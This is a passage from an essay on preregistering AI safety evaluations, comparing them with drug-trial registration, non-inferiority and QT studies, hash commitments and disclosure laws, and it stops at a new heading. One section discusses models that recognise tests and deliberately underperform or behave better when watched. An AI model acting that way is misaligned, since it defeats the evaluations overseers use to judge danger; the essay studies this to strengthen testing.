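Preregistration stops a developer from running a test several times and reporting only the most reassuring run, but the developer can still plan a weak test, follow the plan exactly and find nothing. A weak trial usually hurts a drug company's case, because it will probably fail to show that a useful drug works. But an AI developer that runs a weak test for danger is more likely to get the null result that lets it release the model without extra safeguards.

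A disclosure rule has to work even for a developer that would rather not know that its model is dangerous. Developers don't always want a null result, because they have good reasons to learn about a danger before their customers do. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

### Reporting one run out of five

Suppose a new model from Larkfield, the imaginary developer, can carry out a certain cyberattack, and each run of Larkfield's test has a 70% chance of revealing this. If Larkfield runs the test five times independently, the chance that all five runs reveal the ability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one run misses it. If Larkfield can choose which run to publish, it will usually have one that missed the ability. Larkfield would be looking for a miss, which is the opposite error to the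 false alarm a drug company looks for among 20 outcomes.

A registered plan largely solves this problem. Larkfield could commit to reporting all five runs and to treating the model as capable if any run succeeds. The test would then miss the ability only if all five runs failed, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

Now suppose Larkfield registers the same five runs but gives its testers an afternoon to work on prompts instead of two weeks. Each run's chance of revealing the ability falls to 20%. All five will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). If Larkfield registers only one run, it has an 80% chance of finding nothing while still following its registered plan.

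### Trials that aim to show no difference

Medical researchers have long run studies whose sponsors hope to find no difference. A company may want to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one, perhaps because the new one is easier to take. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so the investigators run a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they consider acceptable. If the margin is 10 percentage points, they have to show that the new drug's cure rate is less than 10 points below the old drug's. This requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie on the acceptable side of the margin.

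A non-inferiority trial reverses the usual burden of proof. Investigators assume that the new drug is unacceptably worse, rather than that the drugs are equally good, and look for evidence against that assumption. A small trial produces a wide confidence interval, so it will usually fail to rule out that the new drug is unacceptably worse.

A safety evaluation could work the same way. If Larkfield's model breaks into two of 10 practice networks, its score of 20% is well below the 40% threshold for extra safeguards. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the testers cannot rule out a true rate of 40%. They could rule it out if the model broke into 10 of 50 networks, because the score would still be 20% but the interval would run from 10% to 34%.

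Preregistration matters here because investigators who choose the non-inferiority margin after seeing the data can get almost any conclusion they want, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out. The same review says that researchers should never present an ordinary trial with a non-significant result as a non-inferiority trial.

A fixed margin penalises small trials but not careless ones. Schumi and Wittes write in *Through the looking glass* (2011) that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless." They imagine a trial in which the randomisation goes so badly wrong that half of each group takes the new drug and half takes the old one. The two groups will have similar results however different the drugs are. In an ordinary trial, the investigators would probably report, correctly, that they found no difference between the groups, but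 in a non-inferiority trial they would probably announce that the new drug was good enough.

Less dramatic failures, such as patients stopping their assigned drug or switching to the other one, can have a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020), such non-adherence often makes a claim of non-inferiority more likely when investigators use the standard analysis, which keeps patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

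It is less clear how often carelessness produces false claims in practice. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 such trials in major medical journals, found that investigators claimed non-inferiority in 62% of the poorly reported trials and 82% of the others. This is the opposite of what one might expect, though the difference was only borderline significant. The reviewers graded how well investigators justified and analysed their trials on paper, which may have little to do with how carefully the trials were run.

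Regulators nevertheless ask investigators for evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial could have detected a difference if one existed. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), doubts about assay sensitivity may make a non-inferiority comparison impossible to interpret. Investigators should state in the protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity and include the assessment in the trial report.

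The most direct way to check that a trial can detect a real effect is to add a third group that takes a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the new trial can evidently detect one. When a placebo would be unethical, investigators have to compare the trial in detail with earlier ones, including on patients' characteristics, departures from protocol and the amount of missing data.

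### A harm that drug companies have to look for

A drug company's incentives are most like an AI developer's when it tests for side effects, because then it too hopes to find nothing. The duty to report serious adverse events covers only the harms that investigators notice, and they won't notice an abnormal heart rhythm unless someone records the patients' heart rhythms.

For one heart risk, regulators therefore specify how thoroughly the company must test. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, which can lead to a fatal abnormal heart rhythm. In 2005, the FDA adopted the "thorough QT study" as the standard test for this effect in most new drugs that circulate in the body (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025, *FDA's insights*).

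Investigators give healthy volunteers the new drug, a placebo and a positive control, which is a treatment with a known effect. The usual control is a single dose of moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval. They also test the new drug at the highest level it is likely to reach in patients, including those who clear it slowly. The study counts as negative only if the upper confidence limit for the new drug's effect is below 10 milliseconds and the investigators have detected moxifloxacin's effect.

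*Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* reports a study that met this standard. The lower confidence limit for moxifloxacin's effect was above 5 milliseconds from one to ten hours after volunteers took it, so the researchers could evidently detect a small change. The largest average effect of volanesorsen was 3.0 milliseconds, and its upper confidence limit stayed below 10 milliseconds throughout. Without the moxifloxacin result, poor measurement of the heartbeats could also have explained the volanesorsen result.

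A company can leave out the positive control if it tests the drug at twice the highest level expected in patients or more. The reasoning is that an effect too small to notice at that level is unlikely to matter at normal ones. The FDA does not accept this substitute automatically. Ji's group looked at thorough QT studies that companies had run since 2016 and found 38 cases in which the company had first asked to use the cheaper route. The FDA had refused 36 of them, most often because the planned exposure was too low. (Companies that got permission mostly didn't go on to run a full study, so the refusal rate among all requests must have been lower.)

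The permitted conclusion also depends on the quality of the test. Investigators testing cancer drugs often can't use healthy volunteers, a placebo or doses far above normal. If they find an upper limit below 10 milliseconds in a trial without these features, the guidance allows them to conclude only that an effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely.

Between 2016 and 2024 the FDA reviewed 424 reports of QT studies, and 70 of them involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval. Ji and colleagues add that no company has had to withdraw a drug from the US market over this rhythm disturbance since the FDA adopted the guidelines. The studies are probably only part of the reason, because companies have also become better at avoiding risky molecules early on. Some scientists worry that companies now abandon promising drugs over small QT effects, or overlook other harms.

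### What a plan for a null result should contain

The thorough QT study suggests what Larkfield should add to its plan for the hacking test.

| Thorough QT study | Larkfield's registered plan |
|---|---|
| Upper confidence limit below 10 milliseconds | Upper confidence limit below 40% of networks |
| Investigators must detect the effect of moxifloxacin | Testers must detect the ability of a model already known to hack well |
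| Exposure as high as patients are likely to reach | At least as much time, computing power and access as a capable attacker would have |
| Narrower conclusion if the controls are impossible | Narrower safety claim if testers cannot meet these conditions |

The positive control gives the plan a standard that Larkfield can fail. Its testers would work on the reference model with the same tools and for as many hours as on the new one. If they have only an afternoon and cannot get the reference model into networks it is able to enter, readers learn very little from their failure with the new model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models, but that almost none report how often their testers drew out the known ability.

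Larkfield could still cheat by working harder on the reference model. In QT studies, the FDA recommends that the people reading the electrocardiograms not know which treatment each volunteer received. Larkfield could likewise give its testers both models without saying which is which, although experienced testers might guess.

Positive controls can also help testers adopt new methods. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) explains that continuous heart recorders largely replaced older machines in QT studies without a formal validation process, because they performed well in studies with a positive control. AI testers who want to switch to a new harness could first check whether the reference model shows its known abilities in it.

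This approach is harder to apply when developers test for an ability that no existing model has. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because doctors already know of drugs that produce the effect being tested for, such as lengthening the QT interval. AI testers would have to use a model with a weaker form of the ability and argue that their method would also detect the stronger one.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions that a developer relies on when it treats a null result as evidence of safety. The developer assumes that its testers drew out the model's full ability, that its staff thought of every important threat, and that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack, although there may be another route to the same harm. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt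 high-risk development if the justifications are inadequate. They concede that nobody can currently justify many of them, especially for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Their proposal could therefore stop a great deal of development, which some readers will see as its purpose and others as a reason to reject it. Requiring developers to state the assumptions in a registered plan would be a much milder step.

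### How much does a clean test prove?

A developer should also say how rare a harm its test could detect. Kaur gives a formula for tests in which a developer sends a model many prompts and none of them produces a harmful answer. The number of prompts needed is approximately:

n ≥ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

- *n* is the number of independent prompts, all of them with harmless answers.
- *p* is the share of prompts to which a model with elevated risk would give a harmful answer.
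- *r* is the acceptable rate of harmful answers divided by *p*. If *r* is 0.5, an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often.
- *τ* (tau) is the fraction of the original odds of elevated risk that remains after the clean result. If *τ* is 0.5, the result halves the odds.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm.

For a harm rate of 1%, with *r* and *τ* both at 0.5, the formula gives 0.693 / (0.01 × 0.5), or about 139 prompts. The exact version gives 138. A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 25% chance (0.99¹³⁸) of answering all 138 harmlessly, and a model with a rate of 0.5% has a 50% chance. Because the safer model is twice as likely to produce this result, seeing it halves the odds that the developer has the riskier one.

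That is modest reassurance. If the odds were even at the start, the chance that the model is the riskier kind falls from 50% to 33%. More convincing results take more prompts, and so do rarer harms:

| Harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
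| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If the harm is ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. If the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, a clean result at that limit cannot even halve the odds, so the developer needs some other kind of evidence.

Which column of the table to use depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to cut those odds to a hundredth. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is too small for that even at a harm rate of 1%. A clean result on it would cut the odds to about 7% of their original value at that rate, and to 77% at a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur aims partly to defend benchmarks against people who call them worthless, and on these figures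 they are quite informative about common harms.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, which they rarely are. Developers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 138 prompts provide about as much evidence as 73 independent ones under a standard correction. The developer would need roughly 262 prompts to match 138 independent ones.

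Developers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which the testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response. Readers can work out the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which matters more to someone using the model.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the underlying rule in 1983 for doctors interpreting studies with no adverse events. The harm rates in the table are assumed, not measured, so the table can't show that any particular model is safe. A clean result is also not evidence about prompts of a different kind from those in the test. But a developer can state *p*, *r* and *τ* in its plan before testing, and Kaur recommends registering the detectable rate and the decision rule for each type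 of harm. Readers would then know in advance whether a clean result could mean much.

### A null result from a well-registered trial

A recent randomised trial shows why good registration doesn't make a null result reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested, with harmless materials, whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work that someone could also use to make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

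The primary outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The investigators registered the trial on the website AsPredicted before the participants began. They filed a detailed statistical plan there after the trial had started, but before the analysts knew who was in which group. In the paper, they declared several changes to their plans, including replacing the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. After the trial, but still without knowing the groups, they also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success from 100 billion to 20 billion copies per millilitre, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original target. In the studies described earlier, most medical researchers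 who changed an outcome never mentioned it, so this trial did very well by comparison.

The trial's weakness is that almost nobody in either group succeeded. The investigators had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose the number of participants accordingly. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss such an effect 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the result would be non-significant at least 95% of the time. By Kaur's reasoning, learning only that the result was not significant should cut the odds that AI has this effect, rather than none, by about a third.

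The other results lean mildly towards AI being helpful:

- 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059).
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the investigators tracked.
- In a later analysis that pooled the five tasks in the trial, the investigators estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

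The investigators say that their pooled analysis was post hoc. Readers should normally be wary of a positive result found after the planned test failed. For a safety question, though, a post hoc sign of danger is a good reason to run a larger trial.

The trial also had no positive control. A third group with a human tutor might have shown whether good help could get beginners through the three tasks in eight weeks. If the tutored group had also mostly failed, readers would know that the tasks were too hard to reveal the value of any help. The result for growing cells suggests that the trial could detect the benefit of help on an easier task, but cell growth was not the primary outcome.

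Elicitation was weak too, because the investigators wanted to see how ordinary beginners use AI. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. A determined attacker would probably practise for longer, and could now use much better models than those of mid-2025. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, none of which participants had to do. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

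The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the investigators say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The investigators also put the signs of a benefit from AI in the abstract, next to the null result. A developer that wanted a reassuring headline could have quoted only the 5.2% and 6.6% and still reported the registered primary outcome.

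### Red teaming without a script

In open-ended red teaming, experts try anything they can think of to make a model misbehave. They choose each prompt based on the model's last answer, so they cannot write the prompts in advance. A script would also make them worse at finding unanticipated dangers, which is the main reason to employ them.

As with elicitation, a developer can still register the test conditions, including how many teams will take part, their expertise, time and access, and what will count as a serious finding. It can also promise to report every serious finding, which would prevent it from hiring five teams and reporting only the result of the one that found nothing.

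Kaur would count a hundred prompts from one expert in such an exercise, each building on the last, as a single trial. Larkfield could get independent evidence only by starting again with a new team that had not seen the first team's work.

One skilled team can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures, supposing that a team would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their original value (0.1 divided by 0.9). A developer would need roughly 4,400 fixed prompts to learn as much about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds only to two thirds of their original value. Readers therefore need to know how often attacks succeed against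 acceptable models, which developers leave out if they report only the success rate against dangerous ones.

Measuring the 90% would be expensive. If Larkfield had ten teams attack a reference model and nine succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 55%, a clean result from one more team would only halve the odds.

### When the model recognises the test

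All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Moxifloxacin lengthens the QT interval whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could deliberately underperform, and that testers don't know how to show that they have reached the limit of its abilities.

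Suppose a model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts in ordinary use, but recognises 90% of test prompts and answers those harmlessly. Its harm rate in the test is 0.1%. If an acceptable model recognises tests equally often, a test that finds no harmful answers needs 1,386 prompts instead of 138 to halve the odds that the model is unacceptable. If the model recognises every test prompt, the test cannot reveal the harm, however many prompts the developer uses.

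A positive control may not expose this problem. Larkfield's testers might draw out the reference model's hacking ability nine times out of ten because that model does not recognise tests, or does not change its behaviour when it does. Kaur points out that this success rate would then overstate how often the testers could draw out the same ability in the new model, so a null result would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

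A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens some results more than others. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about its situation. Evidence about its tendencies is harder to interpret. A model that suspects a simulation may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it assumes that nothing real is at stake.

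Developers can report separately the runs in which a model mentions that it is being tested, but this helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A clean result in the other runs therefore doesn't prove that the model would behave the same way in use.

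## Can evaluation plans be registered when the tests must stay secret?

A developer can register a useful plan without publishing its test questions. Readers mainly need to know which tests the developer has promised to run, how it will score them, and which scores will trigger extra safeguards. Little of that would help anyone cheat on a test or build a weapon. The developer can give the more sensitive details to a trusted third party, or keep them private and publish a code that can later be used to prove they haven't changed. Both options require outsiders to take more on trust than an ordinary registry entry does, so it matters how good the reasons for secrecy are.

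### Four reasons to keep a test secret

Published questions can end up in a model's training data. The model may then remember the answers, so its score no longer measures what it can work out. This problem is well documented, and Anthropic had to replace some of Claude Opus 4.5's puzzle scores because of it. Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers' model reports include very little about such overlap. But this is only a reason to hide the questions and answers, because a model can't memorise answers from a registry entry that lists a test's length as 60 questions and its threshold as 80%.

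Some test content is dangerous in itself. McCaslin and colleagues cite detailed information on how to obtain chemical or biological weapons or carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. A hacking test might include a software flaw that nobody has fixed. The case for keeping such content secret rests on expert judgement rather than documented cases of attackers learning from published tests. That judgement seems sound for questions like these, and waiting for such cases would be reckless. But the case for secrecy doesn't extend to the test's name or how the developer scores it.

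Developers may also want to protect trade secrets, such as the prompts and tools they use for elicitation. These can be valuable, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness than with another. But any estimate of how much business a developer would lose by describing its methods in a plan is conjecture, and the developer has an obvious interest in overstating the loss.

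The most speculative reason is that a model trained on a public registry might learn to recognise the tests described there. Models learn from public text, but Astra's frequent suspicion that it was in a simulation doesn't show that it had read about the test. A plan filed after a developer has finished collecting a model's training data can't influence that model through its training, but it could influence the next one, and a model with internet access might look up the entry during the test. A developer could investigate this by publishing descriptions of half its test scenarios, sealing the other half, and checking whether later models recognise the published ones more often. Until someone does, a sensible precaution is to describe what a test measures but not the scenario the model will encounter.

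### Five items that drug companies wanted to withhold

Drug companies made a similar case for secrecy in 2005. In April of that year, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting agreed on 20 items for every trial registration. The industry did not want to publish five of them immediately for some of its trials (Krleža-Jerić, 2005, *Clinical Trial Registration*). All five have rough equivalents in a plan for testing an AI model.

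| Disputed item | Closest equivalent in an AI plan |
|---|---|
| Scientific title | Name and purpose of the test |
| Intervention, including the drug's name | Model version and elicitation |
| Target sample size | Number of tasks |
| Primary outcome | Main metric and threshold |
| Key secondary outcomes | Other scores that the developer will report |

The companies proposed to publish these items later or to have a third party hold them in escrow, out of public view. Journal editors could see them when considering a paper, or the companies would show them only to the WHO. By September 2005 the industry was arguing for a delay until the drug won approval, according to Cancer World's *A trial of strength* (2006).

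Companies feared that early disclosure would help their competitors. They also feared having to apply for patents sooner, which would make the patents expire sooner. In *Clinical trials initiative*, Humphreys quotes a GlaxoSmithKline executive who said that disclosing drug names and trial outcomes early could prevent a patent "in rare circumstances".

Some companies were already withholding drug names from their registry entries. In May 2005, Merck's entries used a vague term such as "investigational drug" for 120 of its 132 trials. Roche said that it had always named its drugs and that hiding the name defeated the purpose of registering.

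The ICMJE editors had anticipated the argument about competition, and replied in their 2004 announcement that greater public confidence in research would make up for the drawbacks of disclosure. In May 2005 they adopted all 20 items, and De Angelis and colleagues warned that they would treat an entry as inadequate if any field was missing or uninformative. But the editors exempted phase 1 trials and let each journal decide about other exploratory work, because compulsory registration might slow innovation. Two years later, they decided to end the phase 1 exemption for trials that began enrolling from July 2008.

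Pressure from the editors worked quickly. By October 2005, Merck had named the drug in all 52 of its new trials and all but one of its older ones. GlaxoSmithKline still used a vague term for 20% of its trials, and Pfizer withheld the name for 10%.

The WHO took longer to decide. In October 2005, its list still marked the five items for possible delayed reporting, according to a table in the National Academies' *Current Registry Activities*. It then asked critics for precise examples of how disclosure could harm them. In early 2006, *Cancer World* suggested that the WHO might accept a delay of six months or a year.

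On 19 May 2006, the WHO announced that it would allow no delay in disclosing any of the 20 items. According to Fleck's *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials*, the WHO reasoned that disclosure before recruitment was the only way to ensure transparency and fulfil ethical responsibilities to patients and participants. Davina Ghersi, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told Humphreys that no objector had given a concrete example of harm to a trial or its sponsor. The industry's international federation replied that the WHO's position was not a consensus. The WHO couldn't compel compliance, so the editors' threat not to publish remained important.

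The five disputed items were also the ones readers most needed. Krleža-Jerić pointed out that ten of the 20 items described the trial and the rest were administrative. Without the disputed five, the description would include only a brief title, the medical condition, the main entry criteria, the type of study and whether it was recruiting. Readers could learn that a company was testing something on women with breast cancer, but not what it was testing or what would count as success.

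*Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, a survey of people who ran trials, found that 53% opposed delaying disclosure of the five items when they were commercially sensitive, while 31% supported it. But sponsors kept registering trials. The number on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 before the editors' policy to more than 40,000 in April 2007, according to the editors' review *Looking Back and Moving Ahead* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007). These figures don't show that disclosure did companies no harm, since they don't count lost patents. US law still allows a confidential plan for some medical devices.

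The WHO's decision supports publishing the outline of an AI evaluation, but not its questions. A rival can't change a trial's result by knowing its primary outcome, but exposure to the questions may change a model's score. The ethical argument also applies only partly to AI tests, because trial participants accept a personal risk partly so that others can learn from the results, and most AI tests have no human participants.

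### Publishing an outline

The simplest compromise is to publish everything except the test items and other sensitive details. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, might file this entry:

- **Name:** Virology troubleshooting test, version 3
- **Purpose:** to find out whether the model can help a novice fix failed experiments with viruses
- **Size:** 60 questions, all secret
- **Metric:** percentage answered correctly, with refusals counted both ways
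- **Threshold:** extra safeguards if either score reaches 60%

When the model report comes out, anyone can check whether it includes this test and uses the promised metric and threshold. Readers must still trust that the questions suit the stated purpose, that Larkfield didn't replace them with easier ones after filing the entry, and that it calculated the score honestly.

In the STREAM checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to reveal a little more by giving at least one sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, and saying whether it is typical. In their made-up example, readers can see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol to enhance a pathogen, but not which pathogen or which trait. They also learn that the question is close to the middle of the test in difficulty. This gives them some idea of what a score means, though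 they still have to trust that the other questions are similar.

### Giving the full plan to a third party

Larkfield could also have someone else check the secret details. The procedure might go as follows.

1. Before testing, Larkfield sends the full plan, including the questions, prompts and tools, to an independent body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. The body checks that the plan is specific enough to test against, records the date and announces that it holds the plan.
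3. Larkfield runs the tests and sends the body its results and logs.
4. The body compares them with the plan and publishes every deviation it finds, leaving out hazardous details.

Carro and colleagues allow for private plans of this kind. STREAM already uses a similar compromise for reports, in which an independent body sees the hazardous details instead of the public. Its sample wording describes a 60% threshold that the developer preregistered with an outside body. But a developer could satisfy the rule on hazardous details by sharing them once it knew the score, whereas a sealed plan requires sharing them before the test.

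The third party can verify almost everything in the plan, including whether Larkfield swapped any questions. Everyone else must trust the third party to be competent and independent, and to protect dangerous material from theft. The third party must also be free to publish unfavorable findings. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion that relied on confidential information, and a similar agreement would undermine a sealed plan. Even an excellent third party can't tell whether Larkfield ran the tests privately before sending the plan.

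The drug companies' escrow proposal had another weakness. If editors looked at the hidden items only when a company submitted a paper, they would never check a trial that the company chose not to publish. The body holding Larkfield's plan should therefore publish its comparison by a fixed date, even if Larkfield has not released a report.

### Publishing a fingerprint

Larkfield can also prove that it kept to its original plan without showing the plan to anyone in advance. It publishes a hash of the plan, the same kind of short fingerprint that can identify a model's weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Larkfield could use one to keep the threshold for its hacking test private until the test is over.

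1. Larkfield writes its plan: "Hacking test: extra safeguards at 40%."
2. A computer generates 32 random characters, and Larkfield adds them to the end of the plan.
3. Larkfield puts the whole text through a public hash function, which produces a fingerprint beginning, say, "b81d42". It publishes the full fingerprint in a registry that records the date.
4. It runs the test while keeping the plan and the random characters private.
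5. It publishes both. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the fingerprint matches.

If the model scores 44%, Larkfield might wish it had set the threshold at 50%. But a plan with "50" in place of "40" would not match the fingerprint, whatever random characters Larkfield tried.

The random characters stop people from guessing the plan. Without them, a reader who guessed the wording would have only 101 thresholds to try, from 0% to 100%. A computer could produce all 101 fingerprints in a fraction of a second, and the one that matched would reveal the threshold. If each of the 32 characters is a digit or a letter from a to f, every possible threshold has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, versions, which is too many to try.

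Once Larkfield reveals the plan, anyone can verify that it is the one Larkfield committed to, trusting the registry only for the date. Until then, no one can check its contents, which could be too vague to be useful. Larkfield could also file ten fingerprints with ten different thresholds and reveal only the most convenient one, or none at all. A registry could prevent this by attaching each fingerprint to a named test and model, keeping every amendment on the record, and setting a date for disclosure. If Larkfield missed the date, the registry would mark the plan as undisclosed. A fingerprint doesn't show that Larkfield reported its scores honestly, or that it hadn't run the test before filing the plan.

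Step 5 isn't possible for questions that are too dangerous to publish. Larkfield could instead publish a separate fingerprint for each question, with its own random characters, and let an auditor privately check the fingerprints against the test logs. The auditor wouldn't need to see every question. If Larkfield had replaced 20 of the 60 virology questions with easier ones, an auditor who checked ten at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one replacement. The public would still have to trust the auditor.

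### Combining the three designs

Larkfield could choose a level of secrecy for each part of its plan, based on the reason for hiding that part.

| Part of the plan | At registration | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, purpose, number of questions, metric and threshold | Larkfield publishes them | Readers compare them with the report |
| Harmless questions | Larkfield publishes fingerprints | It publishes the questions once it retires the test |
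| Hazardous questions | Larkfield publishes fingerprints and gives the questions to a third party | The third party reports whether they match |
| Prompts and tools | Larkfield publishes fingerprints and gives the details to a third party | Larkfield publishes the details after a fixed delay |

Larkfield may ask for an exception, perhaps because even the name of a test would reveal an unfixed software flaw. Krleža-Jerić asked who would approve a drug company's reasons for withholding an item and decide when the public could see it. Here the third party should do both, and it should ask for a concrete example of the harm, as the WHO did. If Larkfield made these decisions itself, it could hide any test it expected to go badly.

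## Who could make developers register plans and report against them?

Larkfield could avoid every check described so far by not registering a plan. Drug companies lost that option because leading journals refused to consider unregistered trials and the FDA refused to approve drugs without seeing their trials. The law also allowed fines, but the FDA enforced it so rarely that the fines probably mattered least of the three.

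AI developers publish model reports on their own websites, so no editor can reject the reports. Developers also don't need a regulator's approval to release a model in the United States or the European Union. Pressure to register plans would have to come from disclosure laws, customers, or outside evaluators whose endorsement developers want.

### What the laws require

The main AI reporting laws require a general policy in advance and results afterwards, but none requires a developer to list its tests before running them.

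The European Union comes closest to having a regulator like the FDA. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

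Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, though it must still follow the Act. A signatory writes a safety framework that sets its risk thresholds. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a model report with its evaluation methods and results before it puts a model on the market.

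The framework describes how the developer will assess dangers in general, but it doesn't have to list the tests for a particular model, with their settings and scoring rules. If Larkfield ran 12 tests and reported 10, the AI Office could not find the other two by comparing the documents, although it could use its powers to ask. The public would know even less, because the Code only asks developers to publish summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce the risks.

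California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

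SB 53 could enforce registered plans without amendment, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. If Larkfield promised in its framework to register every test plan before testing, the law would require it to do so. But nothing requires Larkfield to make that promise, and it could later drop the promise by publishing a new framework with its reasons for the change.

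New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) describes another Illinois proposal, HB 4705/SB 3261, as building on the California and New York laws by verifying that companies comply with their safety policies. Auditors would have more to verify if developers registered specific plans, such as ten attempts on each of 50 networks.

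Two California bills deal with who would do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. Neither proposal would by itself give the auditors a plan to check.

### Registries for models

A ClinicalTrials.gov for AI would hold each developer's test plans, amendments and results in one public database. The more detailed registry proposals would register models rather than test plans. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep databases of the most advanced models. A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public and report its size, training data, the computing power used, and its evaluation methods and results.

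By that stage the developer could already have left out results it disliked, so the registry would need a filing before testing began. The registry would also need to be at least partly public. McKernon and colleagues want it to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", which would mean that only officials could compare the plan with the report.

Their enforcement proposal could work well for test plans. They propose fining developers a percentage of turnover, but would rely mainly on requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered. This resembles the journal editors' rule, except that customers rather than journals would check registration. It could bind developers in the same way if the registration deadline fell before testing.

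Large customers and government departments could demand a registered plan without waiting for a law. Outside evaluators could also refuse to start work until the developer had filed one. Refusal would put less pressure on a developer that expected bad results, because it might prefer not to be evaluated.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding developers that report. Developers would share evaluation results and other safety information with governments, independent experts and each other, but only those that contributed would receive their rivals' reports. Developers would give commercially sensitive details of training only to governments.

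Larkfield would like to know which tests had exposed dangerous skills in a rival's model. But the company with the most advanced model has the weakest reason to join, because it has the most to reveal and probably the least to learn. Members could also share only their reassuring results, unless they had first exchanged plans.

### Evaluators inside the companies

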